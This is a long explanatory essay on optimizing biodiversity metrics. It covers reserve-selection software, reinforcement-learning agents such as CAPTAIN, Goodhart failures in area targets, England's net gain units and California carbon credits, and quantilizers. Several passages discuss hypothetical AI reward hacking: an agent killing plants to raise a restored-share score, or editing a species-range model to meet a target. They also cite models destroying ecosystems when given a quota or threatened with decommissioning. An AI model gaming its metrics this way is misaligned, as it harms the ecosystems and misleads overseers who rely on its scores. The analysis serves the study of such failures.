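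A maximum-coverage problem instead fixes the budget and maximizes the number of species protected. With a budget of 6, the best choice is the wood and heath, which hold four species between them. The snail gets no protection, because the best affordable plan that includes the quarry covers only three species.

Zonation, another common tool, ranks all the land. A simplified version starts with every site protected and repeatedly removes the one with the smallest loss relative to its cost. The loss is the largest share of any species' remaining sites that would go with it. The meadow is removed first because each of its species also has another site (0.5/6 = 0.08). The quarry is next (1/4 = 0.25), then the wood (1/3 = 0.33), so the heath ranks highest. A planner can buy sites from the top down until the money runs out, but this doesn't guarantee that every species will have a protected site.

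Marxan's guarantee is also weaker than the formula suggests. With thousands of units there are too many combinations to check, so Marxan uses simulated annealing, a search that makes random changes to a plan and accepts some bad ones early on to avoid getting stuck. *Multi-scale multi-level marine spatial planning* explains that the search minimizes the cost of the units plus a penalty for unmet targets. If the penalty for missing the snail were 3, leaving it out would give a total of 8, less than the 9 for protecting everything. The user therefore has to set the penalty high enough for the plan to meet the target. *Development by Design in Colombia* describes Marxan as sensitive to several user settings and dependent on experts to review and revise its plans.

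### Learning from a simulator

Marxan and Zonation produce a plan from a single snapshot of the data. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own actions, can produce a rule for responding as conditions change. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions* (Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a fishery. The state is the size of the fish stock, the action is this year's quota, and the reward is the catch, with later catches counting for less. A simulator calculates next year's stock. The program, called an agent, trains on the simulator for thousands or even millions of steps. It adjusts its policy, the rule that links each state to an action, towards choices that led to more total reward.

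Economists know the best policy for this simple fishery: catch everything above a fixed stock level and nothing below it. The agent learned something close to this without seeing the simulator's equations, and its total reward over 100 test runs was indistinguishable from the best possible. Its quotas were furthest from the optimum for very large stocks, which the simulations rarely reached. For Argentine hake, whose numbers fell sharply between 1986 and 2014, the agent would have set much lower quotas in most years and eventually closed the fishery, though nobody can know whether the hake would have recovered. Under this reward, fish left in the sea have value only as future catches, so a high enough discount rate could make it profitable to fish out a slow-growing species, as with the slow-growing timber.

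Lapeyrolerie and colleagues' other example is an ecosystem that deteriorates slowly until it crosses a tipping point and collapses. Conditions then have to improve well beyond that point before the ecosystem recovers. Each year the agent chooses how much effort to put into conservation. The reward is the benefit people get from the ecosystem minus the cost of the effort, and doubling the effort quadruples the cost.

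The baseline was a fixed rule that exactly offset each year's deterioration. Under that rule, the ecosystem stayed close to the tipping point, and random variation eventually pushed it over in most runs. The agent spent heavily at the start to move the ecosystem further from that point, and its average reward overtook the fixed rule's after about 200 steps. In 3 of 100 runs, the ecosystem collapsed so badly that the agent stopped trying to rescue it. Giving up is reasonable if the ecosystem matters only for its benefits to people, but Aldo Leopold, who valued ecosystems for their own sake, would have objected.

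A reward that covers several species also has to specify how to combine their measurements. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to manage simulated sea otters and the abalone they eat. The agents could introduce otters, control their numbers, enforce the ban on poaching abalone, split their effort between the last two, or do nothing. Standard agents, which maximized the average density of the two species, reached a higher total density than agents with a fairness objective, but left the two densities much more unequal.

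The fairness objective gives the scarcer species two-thirds of the weight and the other species one-third. Densities of 10 and 2 score (2/3 × 2) + (1/3 × 10) = 4.7, while densities of 5 and 5 score 5. The fair agent therefore gets a higher reward for the balanced result, even though it contains fewer animals. The formula doesn't address whether balance is ecologically right for a predator and its prey.

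### CAPTAIN and the choice of objective

CAPTAIN, a program by Silvestro and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning to choose reserves. Its simulator can track thousands of species and millions of individuals as human disturbance increases and the climate changes. At each step, the agent receives a summary of every protection unit, including its cost and how many of its species have no reserve yet, and buys one unit if the budget allows. Protecting a unit reduces disturbance there to a low level but doesn't stop climate change. In one simulation, the reserves contained 447 species at some point, but only 421 species survived.

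CAPTAIN trains the agent by making random changes to the numbers in a small neural network, running a full simulation with each altered network, and adjusting the network towards the changes that raised the reward. The reward is usually the total value of the species that survive. If all species have equal value, the agent tries to minimize extinctions. Silvestro and colleagues also trained one agent to minimize the loss of economic value, such as the price of timber, and another to maximize protected area. They compared each agent with random protection over 250 simulations.

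The agent trained to save species did 26% better than random protection at preventing species loss. The economic agent reduced species losses by only 10.9%, because it favoured a few valuable species. The area agent protected 27.6% more land by buying the cheapest units, but 13.6% more species died out than under random protection. It also did worse than random protection on economic value and phylogenetic diversity. Species losses under the economic and area objectives varied so much that neither objective differed significantly from random protection on this measure. Silvestro and colleagues also suggest phylogenetic diversity as an objective, but they measured it only as an outcome.

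The area agent shows how a reasonable proxy can fail even when it is measured accurately. Protecting more land usually helps wildlife, but the cheapest land may have few species that need protection. Silvestro and colleagues warn that area targets may lead governments to protect areas that are unsuitable for farming, mining or fishing anyway.

CAPTAIN generally outperformed Marxan in these tests. When both chose all their reserves at once, CAPTAIN lost fewer species in 64% of simulations, with an average improvement of 9.2%. When both added one unit at a time and CAPTAIN could monitor the changes, it lost fewer species in 77.2%, with an average improvement of 18.5%. Both programs also planned reserves for 1,517 tree species found only in Madagascar, with a budget that covered at most 10% of the island's 22,394 units. CAPTAIN protected at least 10% of every species' range in 68% of its runs,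 while Marxan did so in no more than 2%.

These comparisons probably favour CAPTAIN. Marxan normally minimizes the cost of meeting its targets, and Silvestro and colleagues had to add a budget limit to make the two programs comparable. In the Madagascar data, the cost of a unit also rises with the threats to it, so a limited budget pushes either program towards forest that is already fairly safe.

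In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Optimize Ecological Restoration for Climate and Biodiversity*, Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2026) later used CAPTAIN to choose land for restoration. They trained five agents, each with half of its reward weight on low cost. The agent with the other half on carbon increased stored carbon by 24% and reduced extinction risk for 30% of species. Moving a fifth of the carbon weight to biodiversity reduced extinction risk for at least 71% of species and lowered the carbon gain only slightly. With no weight on carbon, stored carbon increased by about 11%.

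Giving biodiversity a small weight instead of none therefore accounted for most of the difference. This is encouraging for designers who can't agree on exact weights, though the result depends on how often the same land serves both aims. The extinction risks also come from the simulator, which lowers a species' risk based partly on how much of its natural range the species occupies in restored cells.

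### Averages that hide disasters

Most of these agents maximize expected reward, the average over many possible futures. Suppose one reserve plan always loses 10 species. Another loses 5 species in 95% of futures and 90 species in the other 5%, for an average of 9.25. An agent that minimizes expected losses would choose the second plan, despite the risk of losing 90 species.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) instead averages only the worst outcomes. Over the worst 25% of futures, the risky plan's average loss is (5% × 90 + 20% × 5) / 25% = 22 species, so an agent using CVaR would choose the plan that always loses 10 species.

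Quintero Ossa, Silvestro and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expected Value*, tested this idea in CAPTAIN with data on 583 marine species around New Zealand. They replaced CAPTAIN's training method, which scores each simulation as a whole, with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which estimates how much each decision contributed. PPO uses a critic, a second network that predicts future reward. They tried both an ordinary critic, which predicts the average reward, and a distributional critic, which predicts the range of possible rewards. Finally, they trained an agent with the distributional critic, using only the worst quarter of the agent's simulated runs.

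The table gives the projected number of species in each extinction-risk category at the end of the simulation. All the agents protected the same total area.

| Agent | Least Concern | Near Threatened | Vulnerable | Endangered | Critically Endangered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 395 | 86 | 30 | 12 | 60 |
| Original method, 1,000 cells per step | 532 | 24 | 18 | 4 | 5 |
| Original method, 50 cells per step | 545 | 27 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
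| PPO, ordinary critic | 530 | 38 | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| PPO, distributional critic | 540 | 28 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| PPO, distributional critic and CVaR | 548 | 20 | 8 | 2 | 5 |

Protecting 50 cells at a time instead of 1,000 seems to explain why no species remained Endangered, since the original method achieved the same result with the smaller steps. PPO's main advantage was speed, with about 19 hours of training against 58. The distributional critic left fewer species Near Threatened than the ordinary one. Quintero Ossa and colleagues conclude that CVaR didn't improve any measure, but their figures show that adding it to the same critic left fewer species Near Threatened or Vulnerable, though two were Endangered instead of none.

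Each row comes from one training run, so small differences may be due to chance. More importantly, each agent's species counts were identical under all ten random patterns of disturbance. The simulated disturbance was mild and there was only one climate scenario, so CVaR had no rare disasters to avoid. The experiment therefore can't show whether CVaR would help where disasters do occur. Even if it did help, it would protect only against disasters the simulator can produce. If the simulator has no marine diseases, training won't reward an agent for keeping a second population of a species in case disease kills the first.

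The maps from the two critics differed by 48% but had similar species counts. Planners could therefore choose between high-scoring maps for other reasons, such as keeping a village's fishing grounds open. They would not see these alternatives if an optimizer returned only the highest-scoring map.

### What keeps these programs in check

None of these programs has filled a country with beetles or replaced its forests with a seed bank, most obviously because they can't. Marxan can only select planning units, and CAPTAIN can only protect or restore land. CAPTAIN's restoration agents also couldn't choose the most expensive 5% of cells, which represent places where restoration would displace people or infrastructure.

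The limits on CAPTAIN's actions prevent it from exploiting a weakness in its reward. The restoration reward depends on the share of each species' individuals that live in restored cells. If 20 of a plant species' 100 individuals live there, the share is 20%. Killing 60 of the 80 plants elsewhere would raise the share to 50%. CAPTAIN has no action that kills plants, but a general AI agent managing the same land might have one.

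Researchers also have good reasons to widen the range of actions. *Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions* (Chapman, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes a decade-long effort to manage the flow of the Tallapoosa River below a hydropower dam. The planners reduced the river to three states and four possible flow regimes to make the calculation manageable. Chapman and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning could handle more realistic choices. That could produce better plans for the river, but people could no longer check every option in advance.

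Setting a separate target for each species, as Marxan does, is another safeguard, because large gains for common species can't make up for missing the target for a rare one. A general agent's objective could include these targets too, but they depend on accurate records of where each species lives. The tree ranges for Madagascar came from models that predict suitable habitat. An agent that could edit such a model might meet the snail's target by extending the snail's predicted range to a cheaper site.

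People also decide whether to carry out the plans. Quintero Ossa and colleagues note that turning a map into protected areas requires legal, political and public processes that CAPTAIN doesn't model, and they intend it only to inform human decisions. Review works well for reserve maps because a local expert can see that a proposed reserve includes a village or misses a breeding site. Review would be much weaker if a general agent could act before anyone approved its plan, or if the plan involved thousands of linked actions. Chapman and colleagues ask how people can meaningfully oversee an agent that keeps changing its policy as it learns. They mention methods for making an agent defer to experts when it is very uncertain, but these don't help when the agent is confident but wrong.

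The agents are also very simple. CAPTAIN's restoration network takes 16 measurements of each cell and passes them through layers of three and two nodes, so it has only about 60 adjustable numbers. A larger network brought no significant improvement in the restoration experiment. The small network can learn to favour cells with many threatened species and little protection nearby, but it cannot devise a scheme to deceive its designers. A general agent would not have this limitation.

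The clearest failure among these studies is CAPTAIN's area agent, which did badly because of its objective, not because it exploited an error in the simulator. But relying on simulators also causes problems. Chapman and colleagues report that agents trained in one environment often overfit to small details, such as the units of measurement or the length of a run, and may do worse in reality than in simulation. For example, an agent trained on 30-year runs would not be rewarded for preventing an extinction in year 31.

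An agent can also benefit from a simulator's errors even if it can't look for them. In CAPTAIN, protecting land immediately reduces disturbance, but Xu and colleagues caution that protected land isn't necessarily well funded or well managed. Selecting land for its simulated benefit therefore tends to favour places where the simulator most overstates the effect of protection, such as a forest where rangers can't keep loggers out. Training an agent on many different simulators can make it less dependent on any one simulator's errors, but not on an assumption they all share.

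## Environmental measures that became targets for people and firms

Governments and companies also try to raise environmental scores when a treaty, law or market rewards them for it. They are weak optimizers because they compare few plans, have other goals, and answer to courts and voters. But they can do things that Marxan and CAPTAIN can't, such as redrawing a boundary, choosing the surveyor or changing the rules.

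### Protecting land that nobody wanted to clear

In 2010, governments agreed under the Convention on Biological Diversity to protect at least 17% of land and 10% of the sea by 2020. This goal, Aichi Target 11, also called for protected areas to be representative, well connected and effectively managed. The percentages were much easier to measure than the other requirements. Barnes, Glew and colleagues argue in *Prevent perverse outcomes from global protected area policy* that the area protected therefore became the real goal. They compare this to judging a health service by its number of beds, without asking whether it has trained staff or its patients survive.

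Governments can protect land more cheaply where farmers, loggers and miners have little interest in it, and wildlife there usually faces fewer threats. By the time Barnes and colleagues wrote, at least 40% of nations had designated 17% or more of their land. Yet more than a quarter of land ecoregions (areas with distinct natural communities) and half of marine ones had less than 5% of their area protected. Over the previous decade, new reserves had made the global network no more representative than randomly placed ones would have. Only 30% of marine protected areas had enough capacity for effective management.

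These figures fit the argument, but they don't prove that the target caused the problem. Lucas Joppa and Alexander Pfaff studied 147 nations and reported in 2009, before the target existed, that protected land tended to be in places people were unlikely to clear. The target may mainly have rewarded countries for continuing this practice.

Pressey, Visconti and colleagues (2021), in *The mismeasure of conservation*, define the impact of a protected area as the loss it avoids plus the recovery it promotes, compared with what would have happened without it. Suppose a government can protect either 10,000 hectares of mountain forest, where people would otherwise clear 1% over 20 years, or 1,000 hectares of lowland forest, where they would clear 60%. If protection stops all clearing, the mountain reserve saves 100 hectares and the lowland reserve saves 600, but an area target gives the mountain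 reserve ten times as much credit. Manheim and Garrabrant would class this as a causal failure, because protecting the mountain forest raises the proxy with little effect on the goal. CAPTAIN's area agent failed in the same way when it bought the cheapest units.

Impact would be a better target, but nobody can observe what would have happened without protection, so a government credited for avoided loss could exaggerate the threat. Barnes and colleagues suggest estimating avoided deforestation by comparing each forest reserve with similar unprotected land, which would make exaggeration harder.

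### The Red List Index

The Red List Index measures extinction risk across a group of species. Each species gets 0 points if assessors class it as Least Concern, 1 if Near Threatened, 2 if Vulnerable, 3 if Endangered, 4 if Critically Endangered and 5 if extinct. For N species,

RLI = 1 − (total points) / 5N

The index is 1 when every species is of Least Concern and 0 when all are extinct. In a group of ten species, improving one species by one category raises the index by 0.02.

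In *Implications of Goodhart's Law for monitoring global biodiversity loss*, Newton (2011) warned that making this index a target could change both which species get help and how experts assess them. One Red List criterion classes a species as Endangered if it has fewer than 250 mature individuals. If no other criterion applies, an agency gains 0.02 on the index whether it raises one bird's population from 240 to 250 or another's from 60 to 250. The agency would probably help the first bird, although the second is in more danger. It could also pressure assessors to interpret uncertain counts favourably, which would be an adversarial failure.

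Newton bases this warning on Goodhart's law, not on observed manipulation. The index is meant to include only genuine changes in risk, not reclassifications that result from better information, which gives it some protection. But someone has to decide which changes are genuine, and people have more reason to influence that decision once money or reputation depends on the index. Newton recommends safeguards against manipulation of both the index and the assessments behind it.

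### Biodiversity units in England

England has gone further and written an index into planning law. Most large developments have had to meet its biodiversity net gain rule since 12 February 2024, and small ones since 2 April 2024, according to Mondaq's *New And Amended BNG Exemptions Incoming*. The developer must show that the site's habitats, plus any improvements elsewhere, will be worth at least 10% more after the project than the site's habitats were before it. The value is in biodiversity units:

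units = area × distinctiveness × condition × strategic significance

*A globally influential area-condition metric is a poor proxy for invertebrate biodiversity* (Duffus, Atkins and colleagues, 2025) lists the values. Distinctiveness, which reflects a habitat's rarity and conservation importance, is 2, 4, 6 or 8. Condition is 1 for poor, 2 for moderate and 3 for good. Strategic significance adds up to 15% if the site serves local plans for nature recovery. Further multipliers reduce the score of habitats that a developer promises to create if they are difficult to create or will take years to mature.

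In this hypothetical case, a developer owns a 10-hectare field of poor modified grassland, a common habitat of low distinctiveness. The developer plans to build on most of it and turn the rest into neutral grassland, which has medium distinctiveness. The example assumes a multiplier of 0.7 for the delay and none for difficulty, and it ignores gardens.

| Habitat | Area (hectares) | Distinctiveness | Condition | Delay | Units |
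|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing modified grassland | 10 | 2 | 1 | – | 20 |
| Promised neutral grassland, good condition | 2.7 | 4 | 3 | 0.7 | 22.7 |
| The same grassland, if it reaches only moderate condition | 2.7 | 4 | 2 | 0.7 | 15.1 |

The developer can build on 7.3 hectares and report a net gain of 13%. If the new grassland reaches only moderate condition, the result is a loss of 24%, which no one will discover until after the houses are built.

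The multipliers also affect which habitat a developer would choose. Lowland calcareous grassland is so hard to create that its difficulty multiplier is 0.33. With that multiplier, even a habitat in the top class of distinctiveness would score only 8 × 3 × 0.33 = 7.9 units per hectare before any reduction for delay, compared with 12 for the neutral grassland. The multiplier is a reasonable allowance for failure, but a developer seeking the most units per hectare would rarely attempt the rarest habitats.

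### What the first developers promised

Zu Ermgassen, Marsh and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the ecological outcomes of mandatory biodiversity net gain*, studied six councils that had adopted similar rules early. They collected planning applications from January 2020 to February 2021 and found 90 that referred to net gain assessments. They excluded projects that had been rejected, applications with too little information, and one outlier, which left 48 applications covering about 1,000 hectares.

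The developers promised 20.5% more biodiversity units on 34% less non-urban habitat, so the average remaining hectare would have to score about 80% higher than before. Much of the lost area was farmland, so zu Ermgassen and colleagues consider the effect on wildlife unclear. They note that the metric's original designers had recommended a minimum area rule to stop developers from replacing lost habitat solely with promises of better condition.

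Promising to create habitat raises the score before anything grows, so this part of the system is open to causal failure. The developers planned to deliver 95% of the units on their own land, within or beside the development. They planned to buy only 4.5% from other sites, while the government had expected about 25%. Duffus (2025), in *Biodiversity Net Gain (BNG) Policy Overview*, writes that demand for off-site units still appeared lower than expected after the rule became national.

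The developers' own consultants supply the survey data, which leaves room for adversarial failure. If a surveyor had classed the field in the example as poor neutral grassland, it would have been worth 40 units instead of 20, and the developer would have needed 5.2 hectares of new grassland instead of 2.6. To test how clear such judgements are, zu Ermgassen and colleagues gave seven grassland specialists the published survey information for 13 patches. The specialists agreed with both the habitat type and the condition in the developers' reports only 31% of the time, and they never all agreed on a patch's type. The test was too small for statistical inference, and disagreement doesn't show bias, but the results suggest that a council would struggle to prove that a favourable classification was wrong.

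Enforcement is weak too. Government guidance encouraged councils to act only on serious harm to a local public amenity, and a meadow that falls short of its promised condition may not qualify. The slowest habitats in the metric take 32 years to reach their promised condition. *Achieving biodiversity net gain by addressing governance gaps underpinning ecological compensation policies*, by Rampling, zu Ermgassen and colleagues, extended the database to July 2022, with 152 large developments. It estimated that 27% of all promised units had a high risk of non-compliance, because they depended on habitat improvements within developments that councils were unlikely to monitor. The figure does not measure actual non-compliance. The paper also found a simple recurring error in 21% of applications, half of which councils had approved.

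### Whether the units follow wildlife

Even if developers keep every promise, more units will help wildlife only if the units are related to it. *England's statutory biodiversity metric enhances plant, but not bird nor butterfly, biodiversity* (Marshall, Wade and colleagues, 2024) compared unit scores with long-term records from 24 sites. Every habitat's area was set to one hectare, and scores ranged from 2 to 24. Each extra unit was associated with about 1% more plant species, so going from the lowest score to the highest corresponds to only about a quarter more species. Higher-scoring habitats also had plants that were slightly less widespread and had declined more. No bird or butterfly measure was related to the units, although only eight sites had bird records and 13 had butterfly records.

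Duffus and colleagues tested whether a habitat parcel's score was related to the number of ground invertebrates and species found there. They set pitfall traps, cups sunk into the soil, in 14 parcels on farmland and nature reserves in 2022 and another 22 in 2023, and identified many of the second year's animals from their DNA. They found no reliable relationship. Nationally scarce species turned up about as often in low-scoring parcels as in high-scoring ones. The samples were small enough to miss a weak relationship but would probably have revealed a strong one.

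These results point to regressional failure. A developer who doubles a field's units may leave its beetles no better off, and could even replace a rich field with a poorer one. This is partly because the metric doesn't capture differences within a category. Marshall told the University of Cambridge that it gives all cropland a low score, although cropland's ecological value varies greatly with how it is farmed. Duffus and colleagues recommend adding species surveys, which is also relevant outside England because Singapore, Sweden, India and other countries have versions of the English metric.

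The Royal Society's *Ecological implications of nature offset markets in England* (2025) concludes that the present approach risks replacing habitats with smaller, less diverse ones in worse condition. It leaves the question of whether this happens in practice to future evaluation.

### The rules in 2026

A government that finds a target costly can change who has to meet it. Since 6 August 2026, temporary developments removed within five years have been exempt from biodiversity net gain, as have developments of 0.2 hectares or less that don't affect priority habitat on the site. Thomson Snell & Passmore's *BNG Update* (2026) reports that the government also ended an exemption for people who build their own homes, because it was difficult to enforce. Small developments that still have to comply can now go straight to off-site units. The 10% rule has applied to nationally significant infrastructure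 projects since 2 November.

The government expects the 0.2-hectare exemption to free about half of the residential permissions that would otherwise have needed a net gain, according to Mondaq's *Government Proposes Targeted Biodiversity Net Gain Reforms*. Because small sites contain little habitat, the government estimates that the exemption will reduce the number of existing units developers must compensate for by only about 12%. This is defensible if the main aim is to cut paperwork. But the government's advisers, the Regulatory Policy Committee, judged the supporting impact assessment not fit for purpose. They said it failed to make a case for intervening or to explain why the balance between business and the environment had changed.

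A larger exemption may follow for housing on previously developed land of up to 1.5 hectares. The chancellor announced it in November, according to Legal 500's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026), but the timetable is still to come. An earlier option of 2.5 hectares, combined with the 0.2-hectare exemption, could have cut demand for off-site units by up to 48%, according to Chambers. The government also plans to relax the penalty for buying units far from the development. Gowling WLG explains that the penalty will depend on the boundaries of 48 nature recovery areas, whereas the existing rule uses boundaries that include those of 337 local planning authorities. Developers will therefore be able to meet the target with habitat further from the people and animals affected by the loss.

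The exemptions create new thresholds that developers could exploit. A landowner with 0.3 hectares might try to split a project into two applications to qualify. The rules for temporary developments restrict a similar tactic, since a series of permissions for the same development doesn't qualify if the total period exceeds five years.

### California's forest carbon credits

California lets companies cover part of their greenhouse gas emissions by buying credits from forest owners. An owner can earn credits at the start of a project if the forest stores more carbon per hectare than the average for its region and broad forest type. The reasoning is that the owner might otherwise have logged the forest down to the average.

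Suppose a region is half wet coastal forest, with 300 tonnes of carbon per hectare, and half dry inland forest, with 100. The regional average is 200. An owner with typical coastal forest earns credits for the 100 tonnes per hectare above the average, while an inland owner earns nothing. The average is correct for the region as a whole but too low for the coast and too high for the inland forest, so only coastal owners have a reason to join.

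Grayson Badgley and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic over-crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program*, tested this by comparing project records with detailed forest inventories. When they compared each project with forests of more similar species, they found that the programme had issued about 30 million tonnes of excess credits, or 29% of the credits they analysed (90% confidence interval 20 to 38%).

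The case is a regressional failure, like the trust's purchase of the wood with the highest bird count, and also an adversarial one, because the sellers choose the forests. A developer who looks for the forests that earn the most credits will tend to find the places where the average is least accurate, even if nobody falsifies a measurement or knows that the average is wrong.

### Companies that choose their own metrics

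Companies reporting on biodiversity often choose the measure as well as the project. Sanchez-Ortiz and colleagues reviewed eight frameworks and tools, including the recommendations of the Taskforce on Nature-related Financial Disclosures, which more than 600 organisations have adopted. Only three offered structured guidance on choosing a metric, and none of those three covered every question needed to judge whether a metric suits a particular company and place. The researchers warn that companies may therefore choose metrics that show favourable trends, or avoid reporting altogether, but they did not measure how often this happens.

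The owner of the hay meadow could truthfully report a score as low as 55% or as high as 110%, depending on which index they chose. Random variation alone could also give them an improvement to report. If eight metrics were independent and each had an even chance of rising in a year when nothing had really changed, there would be a 99.6% chance that at least one rose. The chance would be lower for real metrics because they are related to one another.

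Choosing the metric with the best result after seeing the data is regressional selection among metrics, and it becomes adversarial when a company does it to mislead investors. An investor could reduce the problem by requiring companies to name their metrics before collecting data and keep them for several years. This would not help if the company named an unsuitable metric. Sanchez-Ortiz and colleagues suspect that some companies choose measures such as mean species abundance because they appear so often in published guidance, even when another metric would be more suitable.

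### Targets that worked

Some environmental targets have worked better. Rampling and colleagues point to wetland compensation in the United States, which credits improvements against a static baseline, the site's condition before work starts. In Australia, many offsets instead earned credit for preventing clearance that the rules assumed would otherwise happen. These assumptions were often wrong, so the offsets added little. An inspector can record a wetland's starting condition but can't verify that land would have been cleared without the offset. England also uses a static baseline, which is one of the stronger features of its policy.

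The wetland system succeeded only in that its static baseline helped ensure the gains would not have happened anyway. Rampling and colleagues list North American wetland schemes among those where developers failed to comply.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, a clearer success, limited the production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The measure worked as a target largely because the chemicals cause the damage, so a country that truly stops making them helps the ozone layer whatever its motives. Protecting a remote mountain does not prevent extinctions as reliably.

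Independent measurement also helped. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one of these chemicals, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, although countries reported almost no production. They detected the rise in air samples from distant stations, which a factory can't alter by hiding its production records. Later measurements traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions then fell again.

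Even this target left out effects on the climate. Manufacturers replaced CFCs partly with hydrofluorocarbons, which do not deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016, governments agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons too, thus revising the proxy after optimizing for it had caused harm that it did not measure.

### From weak optimizers to strong ones

These cases suggest that a measure can fail even when people put little effort into optimizing for it. English developers needed only a spreadsheet to find that they could replace a large field with a small meadow in good condition. Software that compared a million site plans would find the same trade immediately, along with others that no consultant has tried.

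The developers' plans also averaged a 20.5% gain, although the six councils required at most 10%. If the developers had kept the same quality of habitat and planned for exactly 10%, they could have lost about 40% of the habitat area instead of 34%. People exceed requirements like this because they misjudge the calculation, want room for error, or like having a park beside the houses. An optimizer set to minimize cost would plan for exactly the required gain. Human cases therefore provide little evidence about extremal failure, since people rarely push a measure far enough to see where it stops working.

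In another respect, the human record may exaggerate the danger. Most of these people wanted money or convenience and treated the index as an obstacle, so a developer had little reason to look after a meadow once the houses had sold. An AI system with the index as its objective would keep tending the meadow if its score depended on the meadow's real condition. But it would have the same reason as anyone else to ignore the beetles, because the metric doesn't count them.

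The published cases cannot show how common such failures are. Badgley's team could detect over-crediting because it had forest inventory data that the project developers did not control. Where no such independent data exist, gaming may have left no evidence. Researchers also have more reason to investigate a target that looks suspicious than one that seems to work.

The remedies people have used also depend on having enough time. Governments took 29 years to extend the Montreal Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons, and they could take that long because the damage built up slowly. England's slowest new habitats will need 32 years before anyone can check whether they turned out as promised. A system that planned every development in the country could commit most of the land before the first results came in.

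## Bounded targets and the Kunming-Montreal framework

Giving a strong optimizer a bounded target is one way to keep it from committing most of a country's land. Once the program reaches the stated number, increasing the measured quantity further adds nothing to its score. Governments already use such targets, including a promise to conserve at least 30% of the world's land and sea by 2030.

### Goals that can be finished

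Suppose a county wants at least 100 pairs of skylarks and scores each plan by the number of pairs or by 100, whichever is smaller. A plan that produces 120 pairs scores 100, and so does a plan that clears the county's woods and villages and produces 5,000. Pairs beyond 100 don't raise the score, so there is less incentive to choose a plan that takes the landscape outside the range in which people have checked the count.

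However, the two plans tie, so the score doesn't rule out the extreme one. A small penalty for every action would break the tie in favour of the modest plan, but the program would then look for the way to reach 100 with the smallest total penalty. It might release captive-bred larks on the morning of the survey or poison every fox in the county. The cap limits how many skylarks the program aims for but doesn't limit what it does to everything else.

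Uncertainty in measurement restores some of the incentive to exceed a bounded target. If the survey has a standard error of 10 pairs, a county with exactly 100 pairs has an even chance of recording at least the target of 100. With 120 pairs the chance is about 98%, and with 130 it is 99.9%. A program that maximizes the probability of success therefore always has a small incentive to seek extra larks, a repeat survey or control over the neighbouring farms. A designer could tell it to stop at 95%, which would take about 117 pairs, but a program that could influence its own estimate of that probability might stop too early.

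A cap also has no effect until the program reaches it. From 0 to 100 pairs, each additional pair raises the score just as it would under an unbounded objective.

### Choosing at random among good plans

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed limiting the search instead of the score. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces her design, the quantilizer, with the example of a program that must win money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. For the hay meadow, a quantilizer would work like this:

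1. The designers choose a base distribution, such as the plans that wardens ordinarily make and how often they make each one.
2. The program ranks these plans by the index.
3. It keeps the best fraction q, for example the top tenth.
4. It picks one of the remaining plans at random, in proportion to how often wardens would have chosen it.

Discarding nine-tenths of the plans makes each remaining plan ten times as likely as before. In general, no plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so for any kind of harm,

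expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of an ordinary plan

Suppose one ordinary plan in 1,000 would wipe out the meadow's butterflies, and the index ranks that plan first. A maximizer would choose it every time, while a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would choose it 1% of the time. This bound holds even if the designers don't know that butterflies are at risk, so it is useful for an index that omits much of what people value.

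This safer approach performs somewhat worse. In the earlier calculation, where value and error had equal variance, the best of a million plans had an expected true value of 3.4. A plan chosen at random from the top tenth has an expected true value of about 1.2, which is still more than the 0.8 for a landowner's best of five plans. A smaller q raises the expected value but weakens the bound.

The bound protects less when harmful plans are more common in the base distribution. If landowners ordinarily drain a wetland in 5% of their plans, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 may drain it in half of its plans. Risks also accumulate, so a 1% chance of disaster per decision becomes 63% over 100 independent decisions, compared with about 10% for the wardens. A quantilizer also won't try to bring back a lost species if nobody ordinarily does.

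### Telling a language model what is enough

A designer could also tell a language model how much is enough. Roland Pihlakas and colleagues tested whether models follow such instructions in the BioBlue benchmarks (2025), a set of simple text simulations. In some, the model has to keep one or more quantities near a target, and both shortage and excess lower its score. In others, it harvests a renewable resource or balances several goals with diminishing returns.

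The models often began well, but in long runs, especially with several goals, they sometimes started to increase one quantity without limit and neglect the others. They usually didn't recover. They had followed the instructions for many steps, so they probably hadn't misunderstood them. The simulations are far simpler than managing land, and developers have since released much stronger models, so the failure rates are weak evidence about current systems. Still, a designer shouldn't assume that a bounded goal in a prompt will produce bounded behaviour.

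*Beyond the greenwash* (2026) accepts that language models generally choose to protect life in obvious ecological dilemmas, but denies that this reveals a lasting bias towards protecting living systems. It warns that the same model may irreversibly destroy such systems when it is given a quota, threatened with decommissioning, or told to treat one metric as the sole objective. Making a biodiversity index a model's only goal would amount to that last instruction.

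### The forms of the Kunming-Montreal goals

The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework* (2022) is the most important set of bounded targets for nature. It has four goals for 2050 and 23 targets for 2030, which differ in whether they give an optimizer a point at which to stop and where that point is.

| Form | Examples | Stopping point |
|---|---|---|
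| Fixed share | At least 30% of land and inland waters, and of coasts and seas, conserved; at least 30% of degraded areas under restoration | The stated share |
| Proportional cut | Extinction rate and risk reduced tenfold by 2050; excess nutrients and pesticide risk at least halved by 2030 | Depends on the baseline |
| Limit at or near zero | Loss of areas of high biodiversity importance close to zero; no more human-caused extinctions of known threatened species | Zero or almost zero |
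| Sum of money | Harmful subsidies cut by at least $500 billion a year; at least $200 billion a year raised for biodiversity | The stated sum |
| Open phrase | A substantial increase in the area of natural ecosystems; native wild species at "healthy and resilient levels" | None until somebody chooses a number |

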